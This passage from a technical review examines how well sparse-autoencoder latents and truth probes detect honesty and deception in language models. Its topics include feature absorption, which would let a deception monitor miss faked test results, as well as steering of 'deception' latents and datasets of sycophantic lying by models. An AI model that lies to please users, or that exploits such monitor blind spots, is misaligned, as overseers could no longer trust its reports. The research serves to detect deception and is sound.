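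In a stricter test of the labels, Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random and let the SAE learn only the thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of these latents still had labels that scored above 0.7. So learning improves labels, but a fair number of random patterns also look meaningful. One label from the partly random SAEs was "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which someone looking for a virtue might have mistaken for one.

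A large dictionary makes false matches more likely. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents. If a meaningless latent has one chance in a thousand of passing a quick test for honesty, a dictionary of that size will produce about 74 false candidates. Korznikov and colleagues make the same point about tests that pick the latent that best matches a concept, since some latents will match by chance.

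Some newer measures do better on such controls. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that on two sets of annotated images, one of its measures, TAPAScore, fell almost to zero for both an untrained SAE and random activations. On an existing measure, CKNNA, the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both say that their results count against the scores but do not show that SAEs learn nothing, which seems right. Their results do mean that a high label score without a random baseline is weak evidence that the network uses the concept in the label.

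### What activates a latent and what the latent does

Labels usually come from the texts that activate a latent, so they describe its input. The latent also affects the output through the direction it passes to the rest of the model, and this effect may not match the label. For example, activating a latent that detects deception won't necessarily make the model deceive.

In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the encoder determines how strongly a feature activates, and the decoder direction determines what that feature adds to the reconstruction. The two are trained together to reconstruct the model's activations, but this training doesn't test how the reconstruction affects later layers.

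In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Even the labels with the highest confidence led to many wrong predictions about which texts would activate a neuron. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no sign of the effects that the labels implied.

Templeton and colleagues tested the two roles separately for a latent that was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a line of Python. It was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. "Errors in code" was therefore a better label than "typos" or "Python". Because this evidence concerned only the latent's inputs, they then clamped it to test its effect on the output. At three times its usual maximum, the model produced an error message for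 code that had no bug. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault. The label fits both the latent's inputs and its effect on the output, although they suspect that many other latents represent other kinds of error.

Another of their latents, labelled "gender bias awareness", fits its label less neatly. It was active on texts that discuss gender imbalances in professions, such as the number of women in nursing. They asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", first normally and then with the latent set to five times its maximum. Normally, the model suggested completions with both "she" and "he". With steering, it explained that people typically complete the sentence with a feminine pronoun, gave only feminine examples, and added a remark about stereotypes. Steering made the examples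 more one-sided, though the label might lead someone to expect less biased text.

Labels are especially tempting to believe when they seem to describe the model itself. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions such as "How are you doing?" and listed the most active latents, leaving out those that were also active for a question about the weather. One had a label about people who answer "I'm fine" insincerely. The label came from ordinary text, and the SAE's training data contained no chat-format conversations. In a chat, the latent may show only that somebody has asked a polite question that people often answer politely. An auditor who took it as a sign that the model was hiding its feelings could therefore be wrong. Templeton and colleagues urge caution and say it is unclear how the model uses these latents.

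The texts used to choose a label should resemble the texts an auditor plans to apply it to. If a latent is labeled based on its activity in novels about liars, auditors should test the label again on conversations in which a model has a reason to lie.

### "Openness and honesty" in Claude 3 Sonnet

The latent closest to an honesty feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* appears in a short case study. Templeton and colleagues told Claude 3 Sonnet a word and asked it to forget the word. The model can't do that, because the word stays in the text it is processing, but it replied that it had. When they clamped the latent, which they describe as representing openness and honesty, the model answered accurately instead.

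This shows that the latent can change one false answer, but it doesn't show much more, partly because a second latent did the same thing. The second latent, labelled as representing internal conflicts and dilemmas, was active just before the model's answer. Clamping it to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it couldn't really forget information. If raising "internal conflict" corrects the answer as well as raising "honesty" does, the correction is poor evidence for either label.

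The steered model disclosed something, contradicted the user's expectation and talked about its own limits, so a latent for disclosure, disagreement or being an AI could plausibly have produced the same answer. Telling these possibilities apart requires prompts where the latents would have different effects. For example, a model can be honest while politely keeping a secret ("I know the word, but I'd rather not say it"). Steering with a latent for disclosure should make it reveal the word, while steering with a latent for honesty should not.

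The original answer was also not obviously a lie. "Forget that I said that" is normally a request to stop mentioning something, and a person who agrees to it isn't claiming to have erased a memory. Templeton and colleagues call the model's responses untruthful, which is fair on a literal reading. But clamping a latent doesn't show whether the model represented its answer as false.

### The deception features of Qwen3-4B

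In their secret-word experiment, Lim and colleagues counted even an honest "I can't share that" as deception. Most of the labels in their list of 112 "deception features" also refer to something other than deception. The labels came with the transcoders, and only two in the list contain the word "deception" ("concealment and deception" and "deception and perception"). More than two dozen are simply "secret", and nine refer to the opposite of concealment, including "reveal", "disclosure" and "unveiling". Latent 95840 in layer 8 appears under three names ("secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality"), and two others appear twice, so the list contains fewer than 112 distinct latents.

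Much of this is due to how the latents were selected. A search that starts from words such as "hidden" will find latents for hiding, whether or not the model is deceiving anyone. Lim and colleagues also chose the latents by hand. They acknowledge that a deception feature has no standard definition and that their judgement may have biased the choice.

Their steering results also need careful interpretation. They replaced a latent's activity x with x + 5x in positive steering and x − 5x in negative steering, which multiplies it by 6 and −4 respectively. A ReLU latent's activity is never negative, so negative steering pushes the model into a state that the latent could not normally produce. This made the model reveal the word in every case, which shows that the intervention was powerful. Switching the latents off by setting their activity to zero would have been a better test of whether the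 model needs them to keep a secret.

The formula also affects the comparison with other latents. If a latent is inactive, x is zero, and both kinds of steering leave it at zero. Lim and colleagues compared the ten most common latents, each present in 55% to 95% of prompts, with groups of ten drawn at random from the rest of the list. Steering had fewer chances to change the rarer latents, so some of the advantage of the top ten may come from how often they were active. Since every group came from the same list, the comparison can't show whether ten latents with unrelated labels would have done as well.

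Positive steering is harder to reconcile with the name, because it made the model reveal the word in 50% of the cases where it had been hiding it. The labels make more sense as descriptions of input. A latent that is active because the prompt says something is secret may help the model withhold it, but multiplying that activity by 6 could also draw attention to the secret word or simply disrupt the model. Lim and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these possibilities. They do give a reason to call the latents "secrecy" features, as long as that name is treated as a claim about the prompts.

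### Deception latents and reports of experience

The last case depends much more on the labels. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. While it answered, they steered two to four SAE latents with labels about deception or roleplay, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona".

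The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials when Berg and colleagues suppressed these latents, and in 16% when they amplified them. They argue that if the claims were a performance, amplifying roleplay and deception should have produced more of them. Since it produced fewer, they suggest that the model may instead be performing when it denies having experiences. They state that this doesn't show that the model is conscious.

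The argument requires that the latents make the model deceive or play a role, not merely respond to texts about deception. To check this separately, Berg and colleagues ran the same steering on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The model's average truthfulness was 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and suppression gave the higher score in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. This is the right kind of check because it looks at the effect on output in a setting unrelated to consciousness.

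The gap between 0.44 with suppression and 0.20 with amplification doesn't show which kind of steering caused it. If the unsteered model scores about 0.44, then suppression did nothing for truthfulness and amplification caused the whole gap, as almost any strong enough disturbance could. TruthfulQA also measures accuracy at least as much as honesty, since a model can repeat a misconception without deceiving anybody. Even with suppression, the model scored less than half the maximum, so suppression hardly makes its answers trustworthy in general.

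Suppose the labels correctly describe the input that activates a latent but misdescribe its effect on output. Amplifying a latent for deception might then make the model generate text about deception, just as amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge latent makes a model generate text about the bridge. Some of the amplified answers fit this description very well. One describes the model as "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and another describes the model's words as a fabrication. Forcing the theme of illusion on a model may well make it describe its awareness as an illusion, which would produce denials of awareness without making them any less sincere.

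Another latent is labeled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". Texts that activate it presumably mention that the speaker is an AI. Amplifying it could strengthen this information, which would also lead the model to deny having experiences. Suppressing it would then weaken the information, and the resulting claims of experience would be less informed and no more honest.

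Berg and colleagues' controls rule out some simpler explanations. The same steering produced no claims of experience after three other kinds of prompt, and it had little systematic effect on the model's willingness to produce violent, sexual or other content that its training discourages. So the steering probably didn't just weaken the effects of the model's training generally. These controls changed the prompt or the topic, but none in the main text steered latents with unrelated labels by the same amount, a test that would show whether the labels matter.

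Even if the labels are wrong, adjusting these latents still changes whether this model, after this prompt, claims to be conscious. But the suggestion that its denials are the dishonest answers would lose its main support. Correct labels would not quite establish that suggestion either, as Berg and colleagues partly concede. The model might produce first-person descriptions of experience by imitating human writing, without representing this as roleplay. Suppressing the roleplay latents would then leave the imitation unchanged.

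A better test of the labels would use lies that researchers can verify, such as those the MASK items provide. The case for calling these latents deception latents would be much stronger if suppressing them made the model stop contradicting its own beliefs, but suppressing unrelated latents by the same amount did not.

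## Do sparse autoencoders recover elementary units?

Most of the evidence from 2024 and 2025 counted against a conjecture, made by some researchers in 2023, that a large enough SAE dictionary would list a network's true features. According to a 2026 reply, however, much of that evidence comes from SAEs that had to describe activations with too few latents. If every latent in such a dictionary were an elementary feature, a single latent for honesty would mean that honesty is elementary, and several that were usually active together would suggest that it has parts.

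### Splitting and absorption

The latents an SAE learns depend on its size. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that identify the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found two latents for the letter L, one active on capitals and the other on lowercase letters. Anyone who needs a detector for L can use both latents together.

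Absorption is a worse problem. Another SAE for the same model had a latent for words that begin with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its activations that are on S words) and recall (the share of S words on which it is active), was 0.81, where 1 means both are perfect. But this latent was inactive on "short", a word whose first letter the model could identify. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to a probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active as the main latent is on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the answer. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the latent before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect.

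The identity for food and potatoes explains how this can happen. With i for the general feature (the parent) and j for the specific one (the child), it is

z_i·a_i + z_j·a_j = (z_i + λz_j)·a_i + z_j·(a_j − λa_i).

If both features have strength 1 and λ = −1, the right-hand side becomes 0·a_i + 1·(a_j + a_i), so the parent's latent is off and the child's latent supplies both directions. The reconstruction is just as good with one active latent instead of two, and the penalty on activity is lower. If a_i and a_j are at right angles, their sum has length √2, so a single latent with a direction of length one needs an activity of about 1.41, compared with a total of 2 for separate latents.

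Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations built from four known features, each with strength 1 whenever it was active. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently. The researchers then made one feature (the child), active 5% of the time, occur only alongside another (the parent), active 25% of the time. The parent's latent now switched off whenever the child was present, and the child's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. Together, the two latents were active an average of 0.25 times per input, compared with 0.30 for the two true features. The SAE had a latent for every feature, so a shortage of latents can't explain the result.

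*A is for Absorption* reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and some trained for the study on two other small models. Absorption was more common in larger SAEs and in sparser ones, which have fewer active latents per input. The study's measure probably underestimates how common absorption is, because it counts only clear cases, in which the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

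Absorption would be hard to notice in a deception monitor. Suppose a dictionary has a general latent for lying and a specific one for faked test results, which are common enough to have their own latent. If the specific latent absorbs the general one, the general latent will be off when a model fakes a test result, and a monitor that relies on it will miss the lie. Checking the general latent's top examples would not reveal the problem, because the label "lying" would still fit every text that activates it.

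### Combinations in place of parts

A sparsity penalty can also favour latents for combinations of features, even when the features have no hierarchy. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder could use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so that a blue square activates two of them. It could also use nine latents, one for each coloured shape, so that a blue square activates only one. The penalty favours the nine because fewer are active at once, although the network has only six features. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would favour 100 latents over 20.

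To compare real dictionaries, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They also used two public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Their method, stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary was missing some information, and they call the latent novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller dictionary already had. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead of being added alongside them.

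There were too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, latents below 0.7 counted as novel and the rest as reconstruction latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. When it was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger SAE's. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete. Some reconstruction latents also resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both "blue" and "square".

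Leask and colleagues then tried to break latents into parts. They trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each original latent. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby had parts for sport, Ireland and words that start with R. The parts of a latent for the Android operating system included Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

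This is good evidence that many latents are composite, but weaker evidence that the network's features are. The meta-SAE captured only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German physicists is presumably in the remainder. Absorption could also produce this result. Texts about Einstein are nearly always about a famous scientist, so an SAE can activate fewer latents by adding the directions for fame and science to the Einstein latent's direction. That latent would then be composite, but the network could still have an elementary Einstein feature separate from its features for fame and science.

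### Random seeds and circles

If an SAE recovered a fixed list of elementary features, training it twice should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features even if they differ only in the random seed, which sets their starting values. Peng and colleagues checked this for some of their own SAEs, counting two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In a dictionary of 512 latents, 92% of directions matched between two runs, compared with 87% in one of 4,096 and 55% in one of 32,768. A researcher who finds a "deception" latent in a large dictionary should therefore retrain the SAE and check whether the latent reappears.

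Features that need more than one dimension are a further problem. Engels and colleagues (2024) studied a circle of weekdays in GPT-2's activations, which takes a cluster of SAE latents to reproduce. Even if each latent had an accurate label, such as "Tuesday", no single latent would represent Tuesday's place between Monday and Wednesday, because that depends on how the latents' directions are arranged.

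Peng and colleagues answer that separate features can produce such shapes if their strengths are correlated. In their SAEs, small groups of latents reproduced curved shapes for dates and for colours. Sums of directions can therefore describe a circle, but the directions aren't necessarily the elementary units. If two scores only ever move together around a circle, they would count as one two-dimensional unit under the criterion of separate variation.

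### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues start from one postulate, the linear representation hypothesis in matrix form:

f(x) = Az(x),

where the columns of A are the M directions and z(x) lists their strengths, none of them negative and at most K above zero. The condition that no small group of directions comes close to cancelling out means that, for some γ > 0,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. The activation then determines the strengths.

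The uniqueness theorem needs one more condition, called richness. For any K features, the strengths that occur must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. With two features, this means that if we plot the strengths as points on a plane, no finite set of lines through the origin contains them all. Any exact rival dictionary that meets the same condition on cancelling then needs at least K directions for some text, and at least 2K if it is smaller than the original dictionary.

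Peng and colleagues prove the part about 2K by linking each original direction to the rival directions needed to express it. If the rival dictionary always used fewer than 2K directions at once, one could pair each original direction with its own rival direction, so the rival dictionary would need at least M directions.

The coloured shapes break the theorem's richness condition, which is why nine latents can describe them exactly with one active at a time when K is 2. If blue and square always have strength 1, every blue square is the same point on the plane, so one line through the origin contains them all and a single latent can describe them. If the strengths vary separately, blue squares spread over the plane, and no single latent can describe them all exactly. The artificial activations of Chanin and colleagues also had fixed strengths.

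So the disagreement depends partly on whether the features of real networks vary in strength. They probably do, but a little variation isn't enough in practice to make an SAE learn separate latents, because it doesn't have to reconstruct its input exactly. Suppose a blue square has a strength of 0.9 for blue and 1.1 for square, and the two directions are at right angles. A single latent pointing halfway between them would miss only 1% of the squared length, which is a small error to accept for using one latent instead of two.

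A real SAE also has a limited dictionary, and nobody knows M. The recovery principle covers this case. Let p_i be the share of texts in which feature i is active, number the features from most to least common, and let

T(m) = p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + ... + p_M

be the total for everything after the m-th. Take a dictionary with m latents, at most K active at once, whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It recovers every feature for which

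p_i ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The principle assumes that strengths are well spread and that no feature almost always comes with another. It implies that SAEs learn the most common features first, and that larger dictionaries keep these and add rarer ones.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so for a dictionary of 4,096 latents the guarantee covers at most the 64 most common features. Peng and colleagues recovered many more than this in simulations. But the theory doesn't predict what fraction of a real dictionary should be stable, so almost any sizeable fraction would support it.

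### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, usually for search. Each dictionary was twice the size of the previous one, going from 512 latents to 131,072, and the number of active latents rose from 32 to 128.

About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, again at a similarity of 0.7. For the two models, the figures were 59% and 51% at 512 latents, and 48% and 39% at 32,768. Latents that were active more often were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts.

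When SAEs were trained on different texts, between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary also had a match in another of the same size. For PCA directions, the proportion was at most 15% and typically about 1%. This comparison is slightly biased toward SAEs, because PCA directions must be at right angles to one another and are ordered by how much the data vary along each.

These results count against the view that latents are arbitrary, since unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never have a similarity of 0.7. But they don't show that the latents are elementary. The direction (a + b)/√2, an equal blend of two features at right angles, has a similarity of 0.707 to a, so it would count as a match. The blend 0.8a + 0.6b would match even at a threshold of 0.8, the strictest that Peng and colleagues tried. A composite could also persist if people mention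 its parts together in every collection of text, as they do with fish and chips.

Their test with hierarchies addresses the question more directly. They used the first letter and first two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species from kingdom to genus. For each category, they chose the best single latent and measured its F1 on new examples. Average scores at every level were highest in one of the two largest dictionaries, the opposite of what we would expect if parent features disappeared as dictionaries grew.

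In some cases, a parent was lost and then returned. The table shows the recall of the Google model's latent for words that begin with "a" on four groups of those words.

| Latents in dictionary | "ah..." | "ab..." | "ap..." | "as..." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, the latent for "ab" pointed roughly along 0.85 times a direction for "ab" plus 0.36 times a direction for "a". The direction for "a" was still present, mixed into the latents for its children. Peng and colleagues call elementary features atoms and mixtures like this one molecules. They explain the pattern with a network that has atoms for pets, dogs and cats. An SAE that has only one latent for this family will learn a mixture that is active on every pet. With two latents, it will learn "pet plus dog" and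 "pet plus cat", so no latent is active on all pets. With three, it can learn the atoms themselves.

If this is right, latents for related things should have similar directions only while they still contain their parent. This held for the two-letter beginnings under "a", whose median cosine similarity was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the largest. Peng and colleagues also suggest that the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had too high a penalty on activity. In those SAEs, latents for Alcatraz and other San Francisco landmarks had directions close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, perhaps because each contained a direction for the city. If so, the latents for deception and for openness in the same model might also be molecules.

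### How much of the reply holds up?

The parents may have returned for some reason other than the larger dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same number of active latents (K) as the largest ones, the middle sizes no longer lost "a". They conclude that splitting may mostly be due to setting K too low. This fits the finding that sparser SAEs absorb more, and it is the best part of the reply because researchers can change K. But it means a larger dictionary won't help unless K is chosen well, and nobody knows the true K for a language model. The limit also can't explain every case. In the artificial example from Chanin and colleagues, no setting of the penalty would give the true features a lower loss than the absorbed ones, because the child was never stronger than its parent.

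Peng and colleagues used latents from their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms and wrote latents from smaller dictionaries as sums of them. For example, a latent from the dictionary of 4,096 was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They decomposed it into latents for each of these and a more general one for change. Leask and colleagues had done the reverse, decomposing latents from a large dictionary into pieces that resembled the latents of a small one. Both decompositions are readable, so we can't tell from readability whether the large or the small dictionary's latents are elementary.

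The stability evidence gives some reason to prefer the larger dictionary, but only for latents that recur. There was no larger dictionary to compare with the largest one, and its 131,072 latents may well split further.

None of these tests involved anything like honesty. An embedding model can't lie, because it doesn't write text and only produces a vector summarising what somebody else wrote. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model adds to, as a natural next place to test the theory. Most work on honesty and deception uses activations from the residual stream. The studies by Chanin and colleagues and by Leask and colleagues used them too.

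Even in the hierarchy of places, the researchers could not reliably detect a city's continent with a dictionary of any size until they put the city's name into the question "what continent is [city] in". The continent seems to have been easy to find only when the text made it relevant. Similarly, a model that writes a misleading product description might represent each claim about the product without clearly representing the description as deceptive.

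The recovery principle also suggests that rare features appear last. Ordinary training text contains many stories about liars but few cases of an AI system deceiving its own user. A latent for this kind of deception might need a huge dictionary, or training data that include many such conversations.

### If deception has children

Suppose that deception is a parent feature with two children, omission and fabrication. Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle for families in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is, although a real lie can omit one thing and fabricate another. For such families, a large enough dictionary is guaranteed to have latents for the parent and each child that are active on nearly the right texts, but those latents may not have the right directions.

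The identity for parents and children shows why. If a_d is the direction for deception and a_o the direction for omission, the activations fit a_o − λa_d as well as they fit a_o, for any λ ≥ 0. If λ = 1 and a_d and a_o are at right angles, the learned direction for omission, scaled to length one, is about 0.71a_o − 0.71a_d. The latent is still active on exactly the same texts, so a monitor could use it. But steering with it at strength 5 would add about 3.5a_o and subtract about 3.5a_d, which could make the model less deceptive overall.

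The activity of the parent's latent also changes, to z_d + λz_o. With λ = 1, a lie of omission with both strengths at 1 would score 2, while an equally deceptive fabrication might score 1. An auditor who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that the omission was more deceptive.

Negative values of λ would bring back absorption. The theorem excludes them by assuming that a child is sometimes stronger than its parent. In those cases, a negative λ would require the parent's latent to have a negative activity, which an SAE doesn't allow. If omission were never stronger than deception, λ = −1 would be possible, and the deception latent would switch off whenever the two were equally strong. Nobody has established whether a network's features meet this assumption for deception. In the meantime, a latent's direction needs a separate test even when the latent is active on all the right texts.

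### Penalising latents that come apart

One could also change the training so that composite latents are less likely to form. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains a meta-SAE alongside the main one and penalises each latent according to how easily the meta-SAE can rebuild its direction. For a latent with direction d_i and reconstruction d̂_i, the penalty is

p_i = exp(−‖d_i − d̂_i‖²/σ²),

where σ² controls how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and close to 0 for a poor one. The main SAE's loss then includes a multiple of the average penalty. The meta-SAE has far fewer entries than the main SAE has latents, so it mostly learns directions that many latents share. A latent for "pet plus dog" is easy to rebuild if several other latents also contain "pet", so the penalty pushes the SAE to keep the shared part out.

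Levinson tested this on GPT-2 large with a dictionary of 20,480 latents and a meta-SAE with 1,800 entries. The main measure, the average size of the correlation between two latents' on-and-off patterns, fell by 7.5% in the best of nine settings. Labels also improved slightly. When a judge model used each label to tell real examples from altered ones, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But reconstruction error was 9.3% higher, and replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE.

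These gains are small, and the improvement in correlation may be smaller than it looks. The ordinary SAE in the comparison had an average correlation of 0.00227, but four other ordinary SAEs averaged 0.00215, with very little variation between them. If all the measurements are comparable, the improvement over those four is about 2%. The labels improved for only 51.6% of matched latents. Results for the larger Gemma 2 9B are tentative because Levinson had not finished training the SAEs for that model. Label scores there rose by 8.6% in the best setting, but the evidence on correlations was mixed.

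The individual examples are more encouraging. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the penalised SAE had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". In Gemma, a latent for "cookies" split into one for baked cookies and one for web cookies. But the labels didn't always improve. The original label for "too" scored 0.727, and the labels for its two parts scored 0.681 and 0.174.

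These are words with unrelated meanings, so an SAE can separate them without losing any shared meaning. If honesty has parts, they probably have related meanings and often occur together, which makes them much harder to separate. A stronger penalty may not help, because correlations between latents rose by 2.6–3.8% at the highest weight Levinson tried. Levinson attributes the rise to the penalty beginning to force apart directions that were similar for good reason.

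## Is truth represented in one way or in several?

Truth is easier to study than honesty or deception because researchers can check the labels. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" is true regardless of the model or its user. If a network represented truth in only one way, a single direction, which researchers call a truth direction, would separate true statements from false ones on every subject and in every grammatical form.

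### The first truth directions

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a direction without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), pairs each yes-no question with both answers. A probe gives the "yes" version a probability p⁺ of being true and the "no" version a probability p⁻, and training minimises the average of

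(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from assigning both a probability of 0.5.

Across five models, CCS got 71.2% of answers right, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the researchers filled the prompt with wrong answers, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS did no worse. The activations seemed to contain the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one.

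In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on simple sentences and their negations in a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters, and its accuracy was only 50–57%. At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without "not" an average probability of 0.97 and sentences with "not" an average of 0.04. These outputs give a very low loss, because exactly one sentence in each pair contains "not". Burns and colleagues had tried to remove such differences by subtracting each group's average activation, but that didn't work here. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that even when the subtraction works, CCS assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

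Probes trained on labelled statements also did poorly on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks as probes on statements about several subjects, then tested them on scientific facts. The probes were right 81–83% of the time on the original statements but only 37–41% on negated ones. Scores below 50% suggest that the probes had partly learned something that adding "not" reverses.

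In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that larger models represent truth in a more unified way. In Llama 2 13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite one. In the 70B model, both kinds separated along the same direction. In both models, probes trained on these number comparisons were also more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

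Marks and Tegmark checked that their probes weren't simply detecting probable text. LLaMA-2-70B's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, so a negated statement can be probable but false. Probes trained to distinguish probable from improbable text did worse than chance at identifying true statements on some datasets of negated statements. But all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments could not separate "true" from "commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann think that no labelled dataset can fully solve this problem, because people can only label statements whose truth they already know.

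### What "not" does

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the trouble with negation by using two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

h = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P reverses when the statement contains "not".

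For ordinary statements, truth therefore moves activations along t_G + t_P, and for negated ones it moves them along t_G − t_P. If we take the first of these as our truth direction and apply it to negated statements, the result depends on

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

When the two directions are equally strong, the detector performs at chance. When t_P is stronger, the detector classifies true statements as false and false ones as true.

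Both cases occur within a single model, at different layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the two directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. In the layers around layer 7, a probe trained on statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on their negations. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, each direction accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, t_G was stronger and the probe worked on negations. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the computation, not a lasting property of truth in language models.

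It's also doubtful that t_P represents truth at all. The product τp is 1 for both "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. It is −1 for both "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is not in Spain". So t_P may only represent whether the two places belong together, much like the "close association" feature that Marks and Tegmark had suggested. On this reading, the early layers represent that Paris goes with France, and later layers compute what the sentence claims about them.

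The general direction transferred well. Bürger and colleagues trained a detector on simple statements and their negations, then tested it on role-play in which Llama 3 8B sometimes had a reason to lie, for example as an estate agent selling a termite-infested house. The detector correctly classified 94% of 104 clear lies and truthful replies. But after removing the two directions, the researchers could still separate true and false statements about cities along another direction, which didn't work for other topics. They therefore claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions.

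### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of cases, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. It proposes that truth directions of every degree of generality coexist, some for a single domain, some for a few and some for all.

Their main datasets cover five types of truth:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
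| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong |

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model multiple-choice questions on science, mathematics and related subjects. They then asked again, adding a message from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's. In the honest cases, the user preferred the model's original answer. The model therefore agrees with the user in both the lies and the honest cases, which differ only in whether that answer matches its original one.

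In the expectation-inverted dataset, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies.

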